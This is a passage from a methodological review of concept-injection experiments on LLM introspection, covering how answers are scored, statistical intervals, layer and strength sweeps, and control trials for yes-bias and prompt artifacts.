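The simplest alternative is string matching, in which a short program searches the answer for particular words. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and uses rules that anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald found their judge sometimes too permissive, and they preferred string matching as the more exact measure in an experiment on how often the model mentions the injected concept.

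String matching works less well for deciding what an answer means. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect injections and ran both a keyword program and an LLM judge on every answer. The program had 13 patterns for detection, such as "I detect", and 14 for denial, such as "no injected". The two methods agreed on more than 99% of answers. When the researchers checked 200 answers by hand, they found three wrongly classed as detections because of phrases like "I detect nothing". These results are very good, but the models had learned to answer in a few fixed phrases, and an untrained model's answers are less predictable. String matching for the concept also misses near synonyms, such as "affection" for "love", which an LLM judge can accept.

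A program can instead use embeddings to measure how close the answer is in meaning to the concept. This catches synonyms, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cautions that such scores reward a model for staying on topic, which the paper calls "credit for sounding right". Its remedy is to have people check a subset of the answers.

Another option is to restrict the model's answers to a fixed format. Ferrara asked the model to choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. A program could read every answer in the main runs. In follow-up runs, most of which kept the vector on while the model answered, 12,309 of 31,200 reports contained no usable choice, so a judge had to label them. A fixed format is therefore least dependable when the injection continues through the answer, as it does in Lindsey's method.

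*Latent Introspection* (2026) measures the probability that the model assigns to "yes" when asked whether someone injected a concept, so it doesn't need a written answer. If that probability is 40%, the model would output "yes" in about 40% of samples at temperature 1, so one calculation replaces many trials. The measurement covers only detection and ignores anything the model would have written next.

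### How much 50 trials can show

Even with a perfect judge, a rate from 50 trials is only an estimate. The usual error bar is based on the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of trials. For 10 hits in 50 trials, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. Lindsey's error bars show one standard error, so a bar around 20% would run from about 14% to 26%. A 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

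Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that intervals based on the standard error are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred trials. In their simulations with 100 trials, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. One of the methods they recommend is the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$ for 95%:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

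For 10 hits in 50 trials, this comes to $(0.238 \pm 0.117)/1.077$, or about 11% to 33%. A second model with 5 hits in 50 trials would have an interval of about 4% to 21%. The first model's hit rate is twice as high, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance.

The standard error formula fails when the count is zero. With no false positives in 100 control trials, it gives an error of exactly zero, as if false positives were impossible. An exact calculation finds the highest true rate still compatible with the result, which here is about 3.6%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false positives in 100 trials is $0.964^{100}$, or about 2.5%, the usual cutoff for one end of a 95% interval. Ferrara uses a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end, and gets a limit of about 2.5% from zero in 120 trials.

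All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials with the same concept are not, because some concepts are much easier to detect than others. If a model always detected half of the concepts and never detected the rest, running each one 100 times would add no information beyond the first run. The 50,000 trials that Macar and colleagues ran on 500 concepts would then be no more useful than 500 trials for estimating how often the model detects new concepts. Actual detection rates are less extreme, but an interval for that estimate is still too narrow if it treats all 50,000 trials as independent. Lederman and Mahowald's design avoids this problem at any single layer and strength because it tests each concept only once there.

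## Choosing the layer and strength

The hit rate depends heavily on the layer where the experimenter injects the vector and on the injection strength, and a poor choice of either can hide most of a model's ability. No formula gives the right values in advance. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which derives how strength changes a model's next-word probabilities, describes current practice as ad hoc tuning between steering too weak to change the model's behavior and steering so strong that it degrades the output. Experimenters therefore run a sweep, repeating the experiment at many combinations of layer and strength and arranging the results in a grid of layers by strengths.

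### The peak in Claude

Lindsey tested all four strengths at layers spaced roughly evenly through each Claude model. In Opus 4.1, the hit rate peaks at about 20%, in a layer roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Strengths of 2 and 4 do about equally well there, and better than the other two. The other Claude models also typically do best in the second half, though the peak isn't always as sharp.

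Injection works poorly near either end of the model. An early layer may not yet represent the concept cleanly, and after a late layer the model has little computation left to register the change. When Lindsey injected at later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without recognizing an injected thought, or recognized one too late, as in the "amphitheaters" answer.

The best layer also depends on the task. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model has to report an injected concept and repeat the sentence it is reading, without confusing the two. The same layer works best here for Opus 4 and 4.1. But an earlier layer works best in the experiment that asks a model whether it meant to say an out-of-place word. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the models use different mechanisms for the two kinds of task, so a layer that works for one may not work for the other.

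### What the wrong strength produces

If the injection is too weak, the model usually denies detecting anything, as it would on a control trial. With a stronger injection, the concept may affect the wording of the answer even though the model still denies detecting it, as in the "ocean" trial. Lindsey allows that in such cases the model may have registered the injection but something else, such as an impulse to refuse, kept it from reporting this.

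At a strength of 2, Opus 4.1 noticed and named both "dust" and "poetry". It described the second as "a gentle intrusion or a whisper" before suggesting that it had to do with language or poetry. At high strengths, the same two concepts take over the answer. "Dust" leads the model to describe a speck of dust. With "poetry", it ignores the question and begins, "I find poetry as a living breath". With "vegetables", it seems to forget that it is an AI and writes that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Lindsey calls this "brain damage". The model no longer describes the concept as a thought that it has noticed. At still higher strengths, the text is often garbled.

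A short calculation shows why this has to happen eventually. The later layers get everything they know about a token from its residual stream, and in most current models they rescale that vector to a standard size before using it. A large addition therefore leaves less room for what was there before. Suppose the injected vector is $r$ times as long as the activation and at right angles to it. The original activation's share of the squared length of the new vector is then

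$$\frac{\lVert h \rVert^2}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert^2} = \frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

For $r = 0.3$, which is roughly what a raw strength of 4 amounts to at layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B, the share is 92%. It falls to 50% for $r = 1$ and to 10% for $r = 3$. Because the hook adds the same vector to every token from "Trial 1" onward, a very strong injection also makes all these tokens look alike to the later layers, whatever the words were. (In Gemma, the share probably overstates how much of the context survives, because of the few unusually large numbers in its activations.)

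Zou and colleagues used much higher relative strengths, which almost completely overwrite an activation. They injected at only one token, so the model can still process the rest of the prompt normally.

An experimenter can find the upper end of the usable range by asking ordinary questions while injecting the vector. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated yes-or-no questions, high strengths produced incoherent replies that were neither yes nor no, but a strength of 2 did not.

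### Why some concepts stay unnoticed

Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 fails to detect some concepts at injection strengths that are sufficient for others, so the misses can't all be explained by weak injections falling below some threshold, though some may be.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measured how much detection varies between concepts in Gemma-3-27B, running 100 trials for each of 500 concepts at a fixed layer and strength. The model detected the injection in 38% of trials on average. It did so in at least 90% of trials for 55 concepts, including "garlic" (100%), and in none for 63 concepts, including "silk".

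In Gemma, the direction of a concept vector matters more for detection than its length. A longer vector gives a larger push at the same raw strength, but the model detects concepts with longer vectors slightly less often (rank correlation −0.15). To test direction, Macar and colleagues built artificial vectors by starting from the average vector of the rarely detected concepts and moving in steps toward the average of the often detected ones. Detection rose along an S-shaped curve and reached 50% slightly beyond the average of the often detected concepts. The model therefore seems to detect a vector when the part that points in a direction it responds to crosses a threshold. Doubling the strength doubles that part, but it may still be too small if the vector mostly points elsewhere.

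Zou and colleagues found something similar in three smaller models. They compared concepts the models located well with concepts they located badly, and looked at the attention components that influence whether a model reports a change. The well-located concepts caused changes only 8% to 22% larger on one measure, but these components responded to those changes 20% to 80% more strongly.

Some concepts may also go unnoticed because they fit a conversation about whether a model can examine its own mind. When Macar and colleagues injected "irony", Gemma denied detecting a thought but said the situation made it feel like "a character in a philosophical joke". They suggest that the model treated the concept as a natural continuation of its reasoning. With "mirrors", the model similarly denied an injection while discussing the limits of self-perception. "Silk" is harder to explain this way, because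 the model's denial showed no trace of the concept.

No single strength therefore suits every concept. The published hit rates come from a compromise strength, at which some vectors are too weak to detect and others may be strong enough to spoil the answer.

### The sweeps in open-weight models

For Gemma-3-27B, Macar and colleagues got the highest detection rate, about 38%, at layer 37 of 62 with a raw strength of 4. That layer is 60% of the way through the model, close to the best depth in Opus 4.1. Halving the strength to 2 at the same layer cut the detection rate to 10.8%.

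The best injection strength can change when a model is modified. Macar and colleagues also tested a version of Gemma from which they had removed the internal direction behind refusals. This version became incoherent at higher strengths, so they compared the two versions at a strength of 2, where the ordinary model's detection rate was 10.8% and the modified model's was 63.8%. The ordinary model reaches 38% at its own best strength, and compared with that figure the improvement is still large, but about half the size.

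Lederman and Mahowald swept two much larger models, Qwen3-235B with 94 layers and Llama 3.1 405B with 126. The percentages in the table are averages over the strengths they kept and count only coherent answers and denials.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers tried | 20 to 90, every fifth | 20 to 90, every tenth |
| Raw strengths tried | 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 and 6 | Nine, from 3 to 11 |
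| Strengths kept | All five | 7 to 10 |
| Injected trials at the strengths kept | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Highest detection rate | 53.9%, at layer 30 | 31.7%, at layer 30 |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6%, at layer 80 | 4.3%, at layer 70 |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 13.9%, at layer 70 | 12.9%, at layer 30 |
| Sharp dip in coherence | Layers 65 to 75 | Layers 50 to 60 |
| Collapse of coherence | Layers 80 and above at strength 6 | Almost total at strength 11 |

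Llama reports injections only at higher strengths than Qwen does, and strong injections disrupt it more. At strengths of 3 to 6, it detected fewer than 25% of injections even at its best layer. At 7 to 10 it detected more, but its coherence fell sharply when the injection was at a late layer. A usable strength must be high enough for detection but low enough to preserve coherence, and 11 is too high.

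Detection peaks about a third of the way through Qwen and a quarter of the way through Llama, much earlier than in Opus 4.1 or Gemma, so "two thirds of the way through" is a poor general rule. Some of the difference could come from scoring, because Lindsey's peak is in the hit rate, not in detection alone. In Qwen, injecting at layer 30 produces the most detections, but layer 70 produces the most correct names. Macar and colleagues injected at layer 75 when they tested the same model.

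Qwen's naming peak calls for some caution, however, because layer 70 is in the middle of the dip in coherence. The 13.9% counts only answers that stayed coherent after the injection, so Qwen must have named the concept in a smaller share of all injected trials.

### Why detection and naming peak at different depths

The same separation is clearer in Gemma, because Macar and colleagues measured naming with the forced naming rate, for which they wrote the model's claim of detection themselves. The detection rate peaks when they inject at middle layers, while the forced naming rate keeps rising toward the late layers.

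Ordinary steering is enough for forced naming. It works especially well near the end of the model, where the vector is close to the stage that turns activations into words and few layers remain to weaken or redirect it.

Detection requires further computation after the injection. In Gemma, the most important single step that Macar and colleagues found takes place at layer 45. An injection at layer 37 comes eight layers before that step, while an injection at layer 50 comes too late to affect it. The later injection can still put "bread" into the answer, but the model has less opportunity to detect it.

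A hit requires both detecting the concept and naming it correctly, so the best layer for hits is a compromise between the two. Macar and colleagues found that at middle-to-late layers, the concepts Gemma detects more often also tend to be the ones it names more often. They found no positive relationship at earlier layers.

The relative size of the injection may also contribute to this pattern, because the same raw strength produces a relatively larger injection at Gemma's later layers. A larger injection would by itself make the concept easier to name, and it could garble more of the answers in which the model might have reported a detection. Repeating the sweep at a constant relative strength would separate this effect from the effect of depth.

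### Why the best cell looks better than it is

The highest hit rate in a sweep overestimates that cell's true rate on average. With only 50 trials per cell, some cells will score well by luck, for instance because their trials happened to use concepts that are easy to detect, and picking the highest score favors these cells.

Suppose a grid has 80 cells (20 layers by four strengths), each tested with 50 trials, and the model's true hit rate is 10% in every cell. A typical cell will have about five hits, but the best of the 80 will have between 10 and 11 on average, a measured rate of 21%. If the true hit rate is 2% in every cell, the best cell will have a measured rate of about 8%.

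Judging errors make this worse. If a model never succeeds but the judge wrongly accepts one failure in 20, the best of 80 cells will still show a hit rate of about 14%. Control trials don't correct for this. Nothing is injected in them, so there is no layer or strength to choose, and the false positive rate isn't inflated by picking the highest of many estimates, as the hit rate is.

Real grids aren't flat like this. In most cells the model has little chance of a hit, so the inflation comes from the few cells that are close to the best. If four cells all have a true rate of 18%, the highest measured rate will be about 24% on average, which is a more realistic guide to how far off a published figure might be. The inflation also affects comparisons between models, because Lindsey compares the Claude models at the best cell of each. Luck raises every model's score somewhat, and it can account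 for most of a weak model's score.

Luck probably accounts for only a small part of Opus 4.1's 20% success rate. Strengths of 2 and 4 did about equally well, so both would have had to be lucky. Opus 4, a separate model, reached a similar rate. Lindsey also reused the chosen layer with a strength of 2 on five further lists of 50 words, most of them new, and Opus 4.1 detected and named some concepts from every list. With a slightly different prompt, it succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. If Lindsey kept the layer and strength selected in the first sweep, these trials come close to a fresh test, although 50 trials leave a wide margin of error.

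Larger samples reduce the problem. Lederman and Mahowald ran 821 trials per cell and averaged over strengths instead of picking the best one. Macar and colleagues evaluated the injection layers on 500 concepts. With samples this large, luck can add a few percentage points at most, except in cells where few coherent answers remain.

### Tuning on one set and testing on another

The standard way to keep luck from inflating the hit rate is to choose the layer and strength on one set of trials and measure the hit rate on another. New trials with the same concepts are enough for this, but trials with new concepts also test whether the setting works beyond the concepts used to choose it.

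In their September 2026 study, Zou and colleagues chose a layer and strength for the task of finding which of ten tokens carries the injection. For each model, they tried every layer at eight relative strengths, which gave between 256 and 384 combinations, and ran 1,000 trials of each. These trials used 1,000 common words as concepts and 30 groups of ten tokens as positions. They chose the combination with the most correct answers and kept it fixed for the final test, which used different concepts and 30 new groups that shared no tokens with the earlier ones.

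| Model | Layers in the model | Chosen layer, counting from 0 | Chosen relative strength | Injections located in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3 | 3 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0 | 6 | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0 | 5 | 66% |

The last column is an average over six ways of labeling the ten positions. Random guessing among the positions would give 10%. Because the test trials weren't used to choose the layer and strength, these results can't be explained by picking a combination that scored well by chance.

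The chosen layers are the first or nearly the first in each model, far from two thirds of the way through. The task may explain this. When only one token carries the injection, attention has to move that information to the end of the prompt, where the model answers, and an early injection leaves nearly all the layers to do this. For two of the models, the best layer was the earliest one available, so the search could not be extended past it to check for a better one.

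But the test doesn't show how well the models would do with an ordinary word. After fixing the layer and strength, Zou and colleagues screened the rest of the English vocabulary for concepts that the models could locate. They kept the best 3,000 words from a quick first round, tested these more thoroughly, and kept the best 300. The 100 concepts in the final test come from those 300. Using new groups of tokens in the final test removes any luck from the screening, but the words are still unusually easy for each model. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their results to the screened pool. The screening is reasonable for their purpose, which was to study how the models do the task when they can do it. Lindsey chose his 50 words at random, so the 20% for Opus 4.1 is an estimate for much more ordinary concepts.

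Separate test data also can't correct for tuning to the wrong quantity. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked small open-weight models whether they had detected an injected thought, and measured how much the injection raised "yes" relative to "no". The whole increase came from a general shift toward "yes" unrelated to the injected concept, and changing the strength only changed the size of that shift. In such a model, the strength with the highest detection rate is the one with the strongest yes-bias, and it would do just as well on new concepts. The paper notes that much larger models like Claude Opus 4 may not have this problem.

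A sweep should therefore record, at each setting, both how often the model detects the injection and how often it wrongly says yes to other questions. Lederman and Mahowald did this by asking steered models whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, the models said yes about as often as when asked about themselves. For a later experiment with Qwen, they used only layers 20 to 35 and strengths of 5 and 6, where the two rates clearly differed.

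## Running control trials

A model may report an injected thought without having detected one, and each possible explanation needs its own control. The model may give the same report on every trial, even when nothing is injected. The vector may push it toward answering "yes" to any question, or make it more willing to accept strange claims about itself. The model may also react to anything unusual, including odd text in the prompt.

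### Trials without an injection

The first control is to ask the same question without injecting anything. Lindsey found no false positives in 100 such trials for the production Claude models, the versions that Anthropic has released. Lederman and Mahowald found none in 30 trials with Qwen3-235B and none in 50 with Llama 3.1 405B. With samples this small, the true false positive rates could be as high as about 12% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. Qwen's detection rate of 53.9% at its best layer is far above 12%. But at their worst layers both models report only about 4% of injections, and there are too few control trials to show that this is higher than the false positive rate.

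Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models. They share a base model with the released versions, but Anthropic trained them to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of them often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there. The helpful-only version of Opus 4 most often reported "apple" or "elephant", and sometimes an umbrella, a carousel or the color blue. But a model with some false positives can still be sensitive to injections. For example, the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 noticed and named injected concepts significantly more often than they raised false alarms.

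Control trials reveal whether a model claims to detect a thought just as often when nothing was injected. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-3-27B claimed to detect a thought on 39.5% to 41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4. Judged on those trials alone, it might rank slightly above the post-trained version, which detects about 38% at its best setting. But the base model also claimed a detection on 42.3% of control trials, so its answers don't indicate whether there was an injection. The post-trained version has a false positive rate of 0%. Lindsey's base models also generally had fairly high false positive rates, and none had a hit rate above its false positive rate.

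The false positive rate also depends on the prompt. When Macar and colleagues described injected thoughts as "strong associations", or asked whether the model noticed anything unusual without explaining the experiment, Gemma and Qwen3-235B gave more false positives. Gemma also gave false positives when the conversation was between two characters called Alice and Bob, or when asked to write a scene about an AI reporting its internal state. A rate of zero with Lindsey's prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a rate of zero with a new one.

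### Does the vector push the model toward "yes"?

Control trials without an injection can't reveal side effects of the injection itself. Lindsey considers whether the vectors might make "yes" more likely in general, or make the model less confident in whatever it was going to say. Since the model's default answer to the detection question is no, either effect could change some of its answers to yes.

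To check whether injection makes models more likely to say yes in general, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the models normally answer no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with 20 questions, such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" and "Are you a human?" For each model, they injected the ten concepts it detected most often at 15 layers and five strengths, which gave 750 answers per question. Without an injection, Qwen answered no to 18 of the questions. With injections, it said yes less than 3% of the time to 17 of these. It said yes 22.7% of the time to the other, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which may be related to its tendency to guess "apple" when it gets the injected concept wrong. Llama answered no to 19 questions without an injection. With injections, it said yes less than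 1% of the time to 18 of these, and 11.2% of the time when asked whether snakes have eyelids.

These results count answers, and a count can miss a real push toward "yes". Let $d$ be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If the model has to choose between the two, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose an injection raises $d$ by 3 on every question. The starting values below are invented.

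| Question | $d$ before | P(yes) before | $d$ after | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 | 0.005% | −7 | 0.09% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 | 12% | 1 | 73% |

The push is the same size in both rows, but an experimenter who counts answers would see many new detections and no yes-bias. Agastya Sridharan makes this objection to Lindsey's control in *Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and recommends comparing the changes in $d$ instead.

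In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about a fiftieth the size of the Llama that Lederman and Mahowald tested. They injected ten concepts, one at a time, into the tokens of a short sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. Without an injection, $d$ was −3.96, a clear preference for "no". After they corrected for this preference, the model appeared to detect injections at layer 0 with a strength of 5 with 97.3% accuracy. But those injections raised $d$ by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999, so the injections had no measurable effect specific to the question about injected thoughts.

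This is a convincing negative result for that model and prompt, but it doesn't show that the hits in larger models have the same cause. Even at layer 0, an average increase of 3.19 leaves $d$ at −0.77, so the model would still usually answer no. The 97.3% depends on the correction, whereas Opus 4.1 reported in its own words that it noticed a thought. Hahami and colleagues accept that the ability may require a larger model. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens on two very large models and found that injections during unrelated questions mostly favored "no".

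Sridharan extended the comparison to 14 open-weight models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths. For each model, he subtracted the change in $d$ on factual questions from the change on the detection question. The difference averaged close to zero (0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16) but varied widely between models. It was 4.14 for Qwen-1.7B and 3.27 for Llama-3B, but −2.79 for OLMo-7B and −2.83 for Qwen-32B. Because of this spread, the average is a poor guide to any one model's result, and an interval that treated the 14 models as the sample would extend at least 1 in each direction.

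Sridharan's more useful finding is that injections tend to move $d$ toward zero, whatever its sign. To test this, he asked questions whose normal answer is yes, such as "Is the Earth round?", and in several models the injection made "yes" less likely. Lederman and Mahowald's results may show the same effect. When they asked Qwen whether an ordinary household fire can destroy diamonds, it said yes without an injection but only 51.5% of the time with one. (They asked each question only once without an injection, so Qwen may have been undecided from the start.) The shift toward zero is Lindsey's second side effect, a loss of confidence, and it would look like a yes-bias in any experiment where the default answer is no.

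Sridharan also asked the models whether the current trial was a control trial. A model that had noticed an injection should say no, but in Qwen-14B the injection strongly favored "yes". One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* objected in the comments that Sridharan keeps injecting while the model answers, which adds noise to the logits. *Latent Introspection* injects only during an earlier part of the conversation.

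A loss of confidence also can't explain the highest detection rates. Moving $d$ toward zero can at most bring "yes" and "no" to even odds, but Gemma-3-27B detects 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time, so something else must be pushing it past even odds. Opus 4.1's detection rate of 20% doesn't rule out a loss of confidence in the same way, so for Claude the argument against it depends on Lindsey's count of answers to unrelated questions.

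Macar and colleagues tested the other possibility, that vectors succeed when they happen to point in a direction that means "yes". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detects, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. If a single "yes" direction were responsible, at most one of the two injections could work, because the other would point toward "no". Gemma reported a thought both times for 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected concepts.

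### Questions closer to the real one

Asking whether penguins live at the North Pole is very different from asking whether someone has put a thought into the model's mind. A vector might not change the model's factual answers but still make it more willing to agree with unusual claims about minds, particularly after a researcher has announced that half of the trials will be special. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote control questions that keep more of the original prompt.

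The correct answer to every control question is no, or at least the steered model has no evidence for a yes. In one set of controls, the researcher claims to be able to make the model see mental images, have hands it can feel, touch things, or see the researcher's face. The researcher says that this will happen on 50% of trials and asks whether it is happening now. Another prompt follows the same pattern but asks whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. In a third kind of control, the model reads a transcript of the injection experiment with a different AI model and has to say whether anyone injected a thought into that model.

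The results are much less reassuring than those for the factual questions. With an injection at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel. In 16.3% of its coherent answers, it agreed that Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, although it always said no without an injection. At many layers, Qwen and Llama reported thoughts in the other model about as often as in themselves, so detections at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

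Qwen's reports about itself stand out most clearly at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6. Lederman and Mahowald used the same strengths at layers 20 to 30 when they asked about the four false experiences, and Qwen never agreed to these as often as it reported an injected thought. Agreement with the cow question peaked at 12% to 16% at layer 30, while detection rates for real injections were 30% to 60%.

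Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering makes the model generally more willing to affirm unusual claims, but that plausibility limits this effect. An injected thought is more plausible than having hands, because a researcher can inject a thought into a language model but can't give it hands. Lederman and Mahowald take the higher rate of yes answers about injected thoughts as consistent with some genuine access to internal states. A simpler explanation also fits. If the vector pushed equally hard toward "yes" on all of these questions, the model would still say yes more often to the more plausible claims, because it would start out closer to accepting them. The table of invented values above shows the same effect. Comparing the changes in $d$ on the hands question and the detection question would help to separate the two explanations.

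Lederman and Mahowald found that their transcript test was flawed because the transcript makes the prompt much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts that presented the transcript as a conversation with the model itself, detection at the early layers was about as low as for another model. When they used a short prompt about a second model called "Chat", Qwen reported far more thoughts in the other model than before, though often still significantly fewer than in itself. An earlier version of their paper took the gap between the two kinds of report as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state and doesn't have to infer it, but they no longer put much confidence in that interpretation.

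### Asking where instead of whether

A different approach is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". If the experimenter injects the vector into one of ten sentences and asks which one, a general push toward "yes" doesn't favor any particular sentence.

Hahami and colleagues tested whether the same Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes-or-no answers had given no evidence of detection, could identify which sentence had received an injection. They listed ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so it only had to supply the number. They kept the list fixed and injected into each sentence in turn, so a model that always chose sentence 3 would be right exactly 10% of the time. The model was right 88% of the time at layer 2 with a strength of 5, 76% at layer 3 with a strength of 5, and 65% at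 layer 4 with a strength of 8.

In a second task, Hahami and colleagues injected a concept vector into each of two sentences and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths so that any preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out. At layer 3, with strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model therefore had information about the injection that the yes-or-no question did not elicit. Its accuracy at locating the injection fell to chance for injections after layer 8, and its accuracy at comparing strengths fell to chance after layer 10. Part of this decline may come from the size of the injections. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to a length of 1 and used the same strengths at all layers, but activations tend to grow with depth, so a strength of 5 is a smaller relative change at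 layer 20 than at layer 2.

The prepared answer already states that there is an injection, so this task tests only whether the model can locate it. Zou and colleagues test detection and location together. Their prompt lists ten unrelated tokens, and the model has to answer with the label of the one that received the vector, or with "none". They read the answer from the logits for the first word, so they need no judge, and the model can't pick up clues from its own text. They also tried different labels and shuffled their order, in case the models associated certain places in the list with certain labels. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of injections the model located correctly, and the second is the share of control trials on which it correctly answered "none".

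| Labels | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in order | 48% / 97% | 72% / 70% | 84% / 93% |
| Letters in order | 62% / 93% | 46% / 97% | 70% / 100% |
| Number words in order | 65% / 90% | 55% / 93% | 82% / 97% |
| Digits shuffled | 44% / 90% | 36% / 13% | 62% / 90% |
| Letters shuffled | 49% / 93% | 30% / 77% | 58% / 97% |
| Number words shuffled | 58% / 73% | 27% / 27% | 39% / 50% |

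For the easily located words described earlier, every model beats the 10% expected from guessing a position, whichever labels it has to use. But with shuffled digits, Llama also named a position on 26 of 30 control trials, which had no injection, so its naming a position was almost no evidence that there was one. It still chose the right position on 36% of injected trials. A model can thus locate injections fairly well even when it is nearly useless for detecting them.

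### Odd activations and odd text

A model that passes all these controls may still be reacting to the fact that something is unusual, without distinguishing a change to its activations from a strange prompt. In Lindsey's experiment, the model is in an unusual state on every injected trial and no control trial, so detecting the injection and noticing something unusual would produce the same results. Singh and colleagues separate the two by adding "gaslight" trials, in which they inject nothing but begin the prompt with a long series of statements such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "Everything is about sushi". If models detect interventions on their activations, they should not report an injected thought on these trials.

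Models often label obsessive prompts as injections. Gemma-3-27B never claimed an injected thought on ordinary control trials, but it did so on 10.9% of injected trials and 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt. Llama 3.1 8B claimed one on 19.6% of ordinary control trials, 35.8% of injected trials and 32.9% of trials with the obsessive prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false positives and a fair number of detections, but they also labeled obsessive prompts as injections.

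In this version, the models could only report an injected thought or nothing, and neither answer describes an obsessive prompt very well. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the researcher explains that a third of the trials contain an injection, a third a manipulated prompt, and a third neither. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried.

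| Kind of trial | Answers "neither" | Answers "injected thought" | Answers "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When there was an injection, the model usually reported that something had happened, but it was almost as likely to blame the prompt as to report an injected thought. This is strange, because the model can read the prompt, which contains nothing about sushi. It also missed most of the obsessive prompts, which any human reader would notice at once. The model did distinguish the two cases slightly. Of the answers that reported some manipulation, 52% called it an injected thought when it was one, compared with 38% when it was the prompt. But the rates varied widely between concepts, and with the other wording the model performed near chance. Singh and colleagues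 conclude that the models' reports fit a general sensitivity to irregularity, and that success on the original task can't by itself count as evidence of introspective access.

The first result may arise because the obsessive prompt encourages the model to claim an injection. The prompt includes the instruction "You must find a way to bring up sushi in every response", but the model is supposed to name the concept only if it believes there was an injection, so claiming one is the easiest way to obey. Lindsey worried about a similar effect on injected trials and found that offering a free choice of topic made little difference, but Singh and colleagues don't report a version of their obsessive prompt with that option. Gemma's low detection rate on injected trials also exaggerates the contrast. The model had to begin its answer with a number, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer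 format suppresses its detections.

Other kinds of odd text don't produce false detections. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." with an unexplained "Bread.", neither Qwen nor Llama claimed to detect a thought on trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues replaced one of their ten tokens with the word for the concept, also without an injection, and the models picked out that position only 1% to 11% of the time. This second test is fairly weak, because one more unrelated word hardly stands out in a list of unrelated words. The "Bread." test is better, because the model appears to have said something senseless just before the question. The two tests suggest that the models don't report an injected thought every time the text is odd, though a prompt that strongly evokes one concept can mislead them.

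It's also debatable how much it matters if a model confuses the two. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, and that a model could pass their three-way test by recognizing some telltale sign of an injection. Their result counts against the claim that models detect interventions, but it leaves open the weaker claim that they detect when their internal state is unusual, which is close to what Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation requires.

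### Reports that take a side route

Despite these problems, the detection question has an advantage over most other tests of introspection. Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that many experiments change something inside a model and then check whether the model describes the change correctly. The intervention may cause the changed state and the description separately, so a correct description may not depend on the state. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing.

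Their concern applies to work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky decisions and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. The models may have examined their own tendencies, but the training could also have separately taught them to take risks and to call themselves risk-takers, as Betley and colleagues noted. Naming an injected concept has the same weakness, as the "love" example showed, but detection largely avoids it.

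Morris and Plunkett wrote in November 2025 that, to their knowledge, thought injection was the only experiment that effectively ruled out causal bypassing. The post and its comments also include a warning that steering is an imprecise and poorly understood method, so something subtler than introspection could cause the model's "yes".

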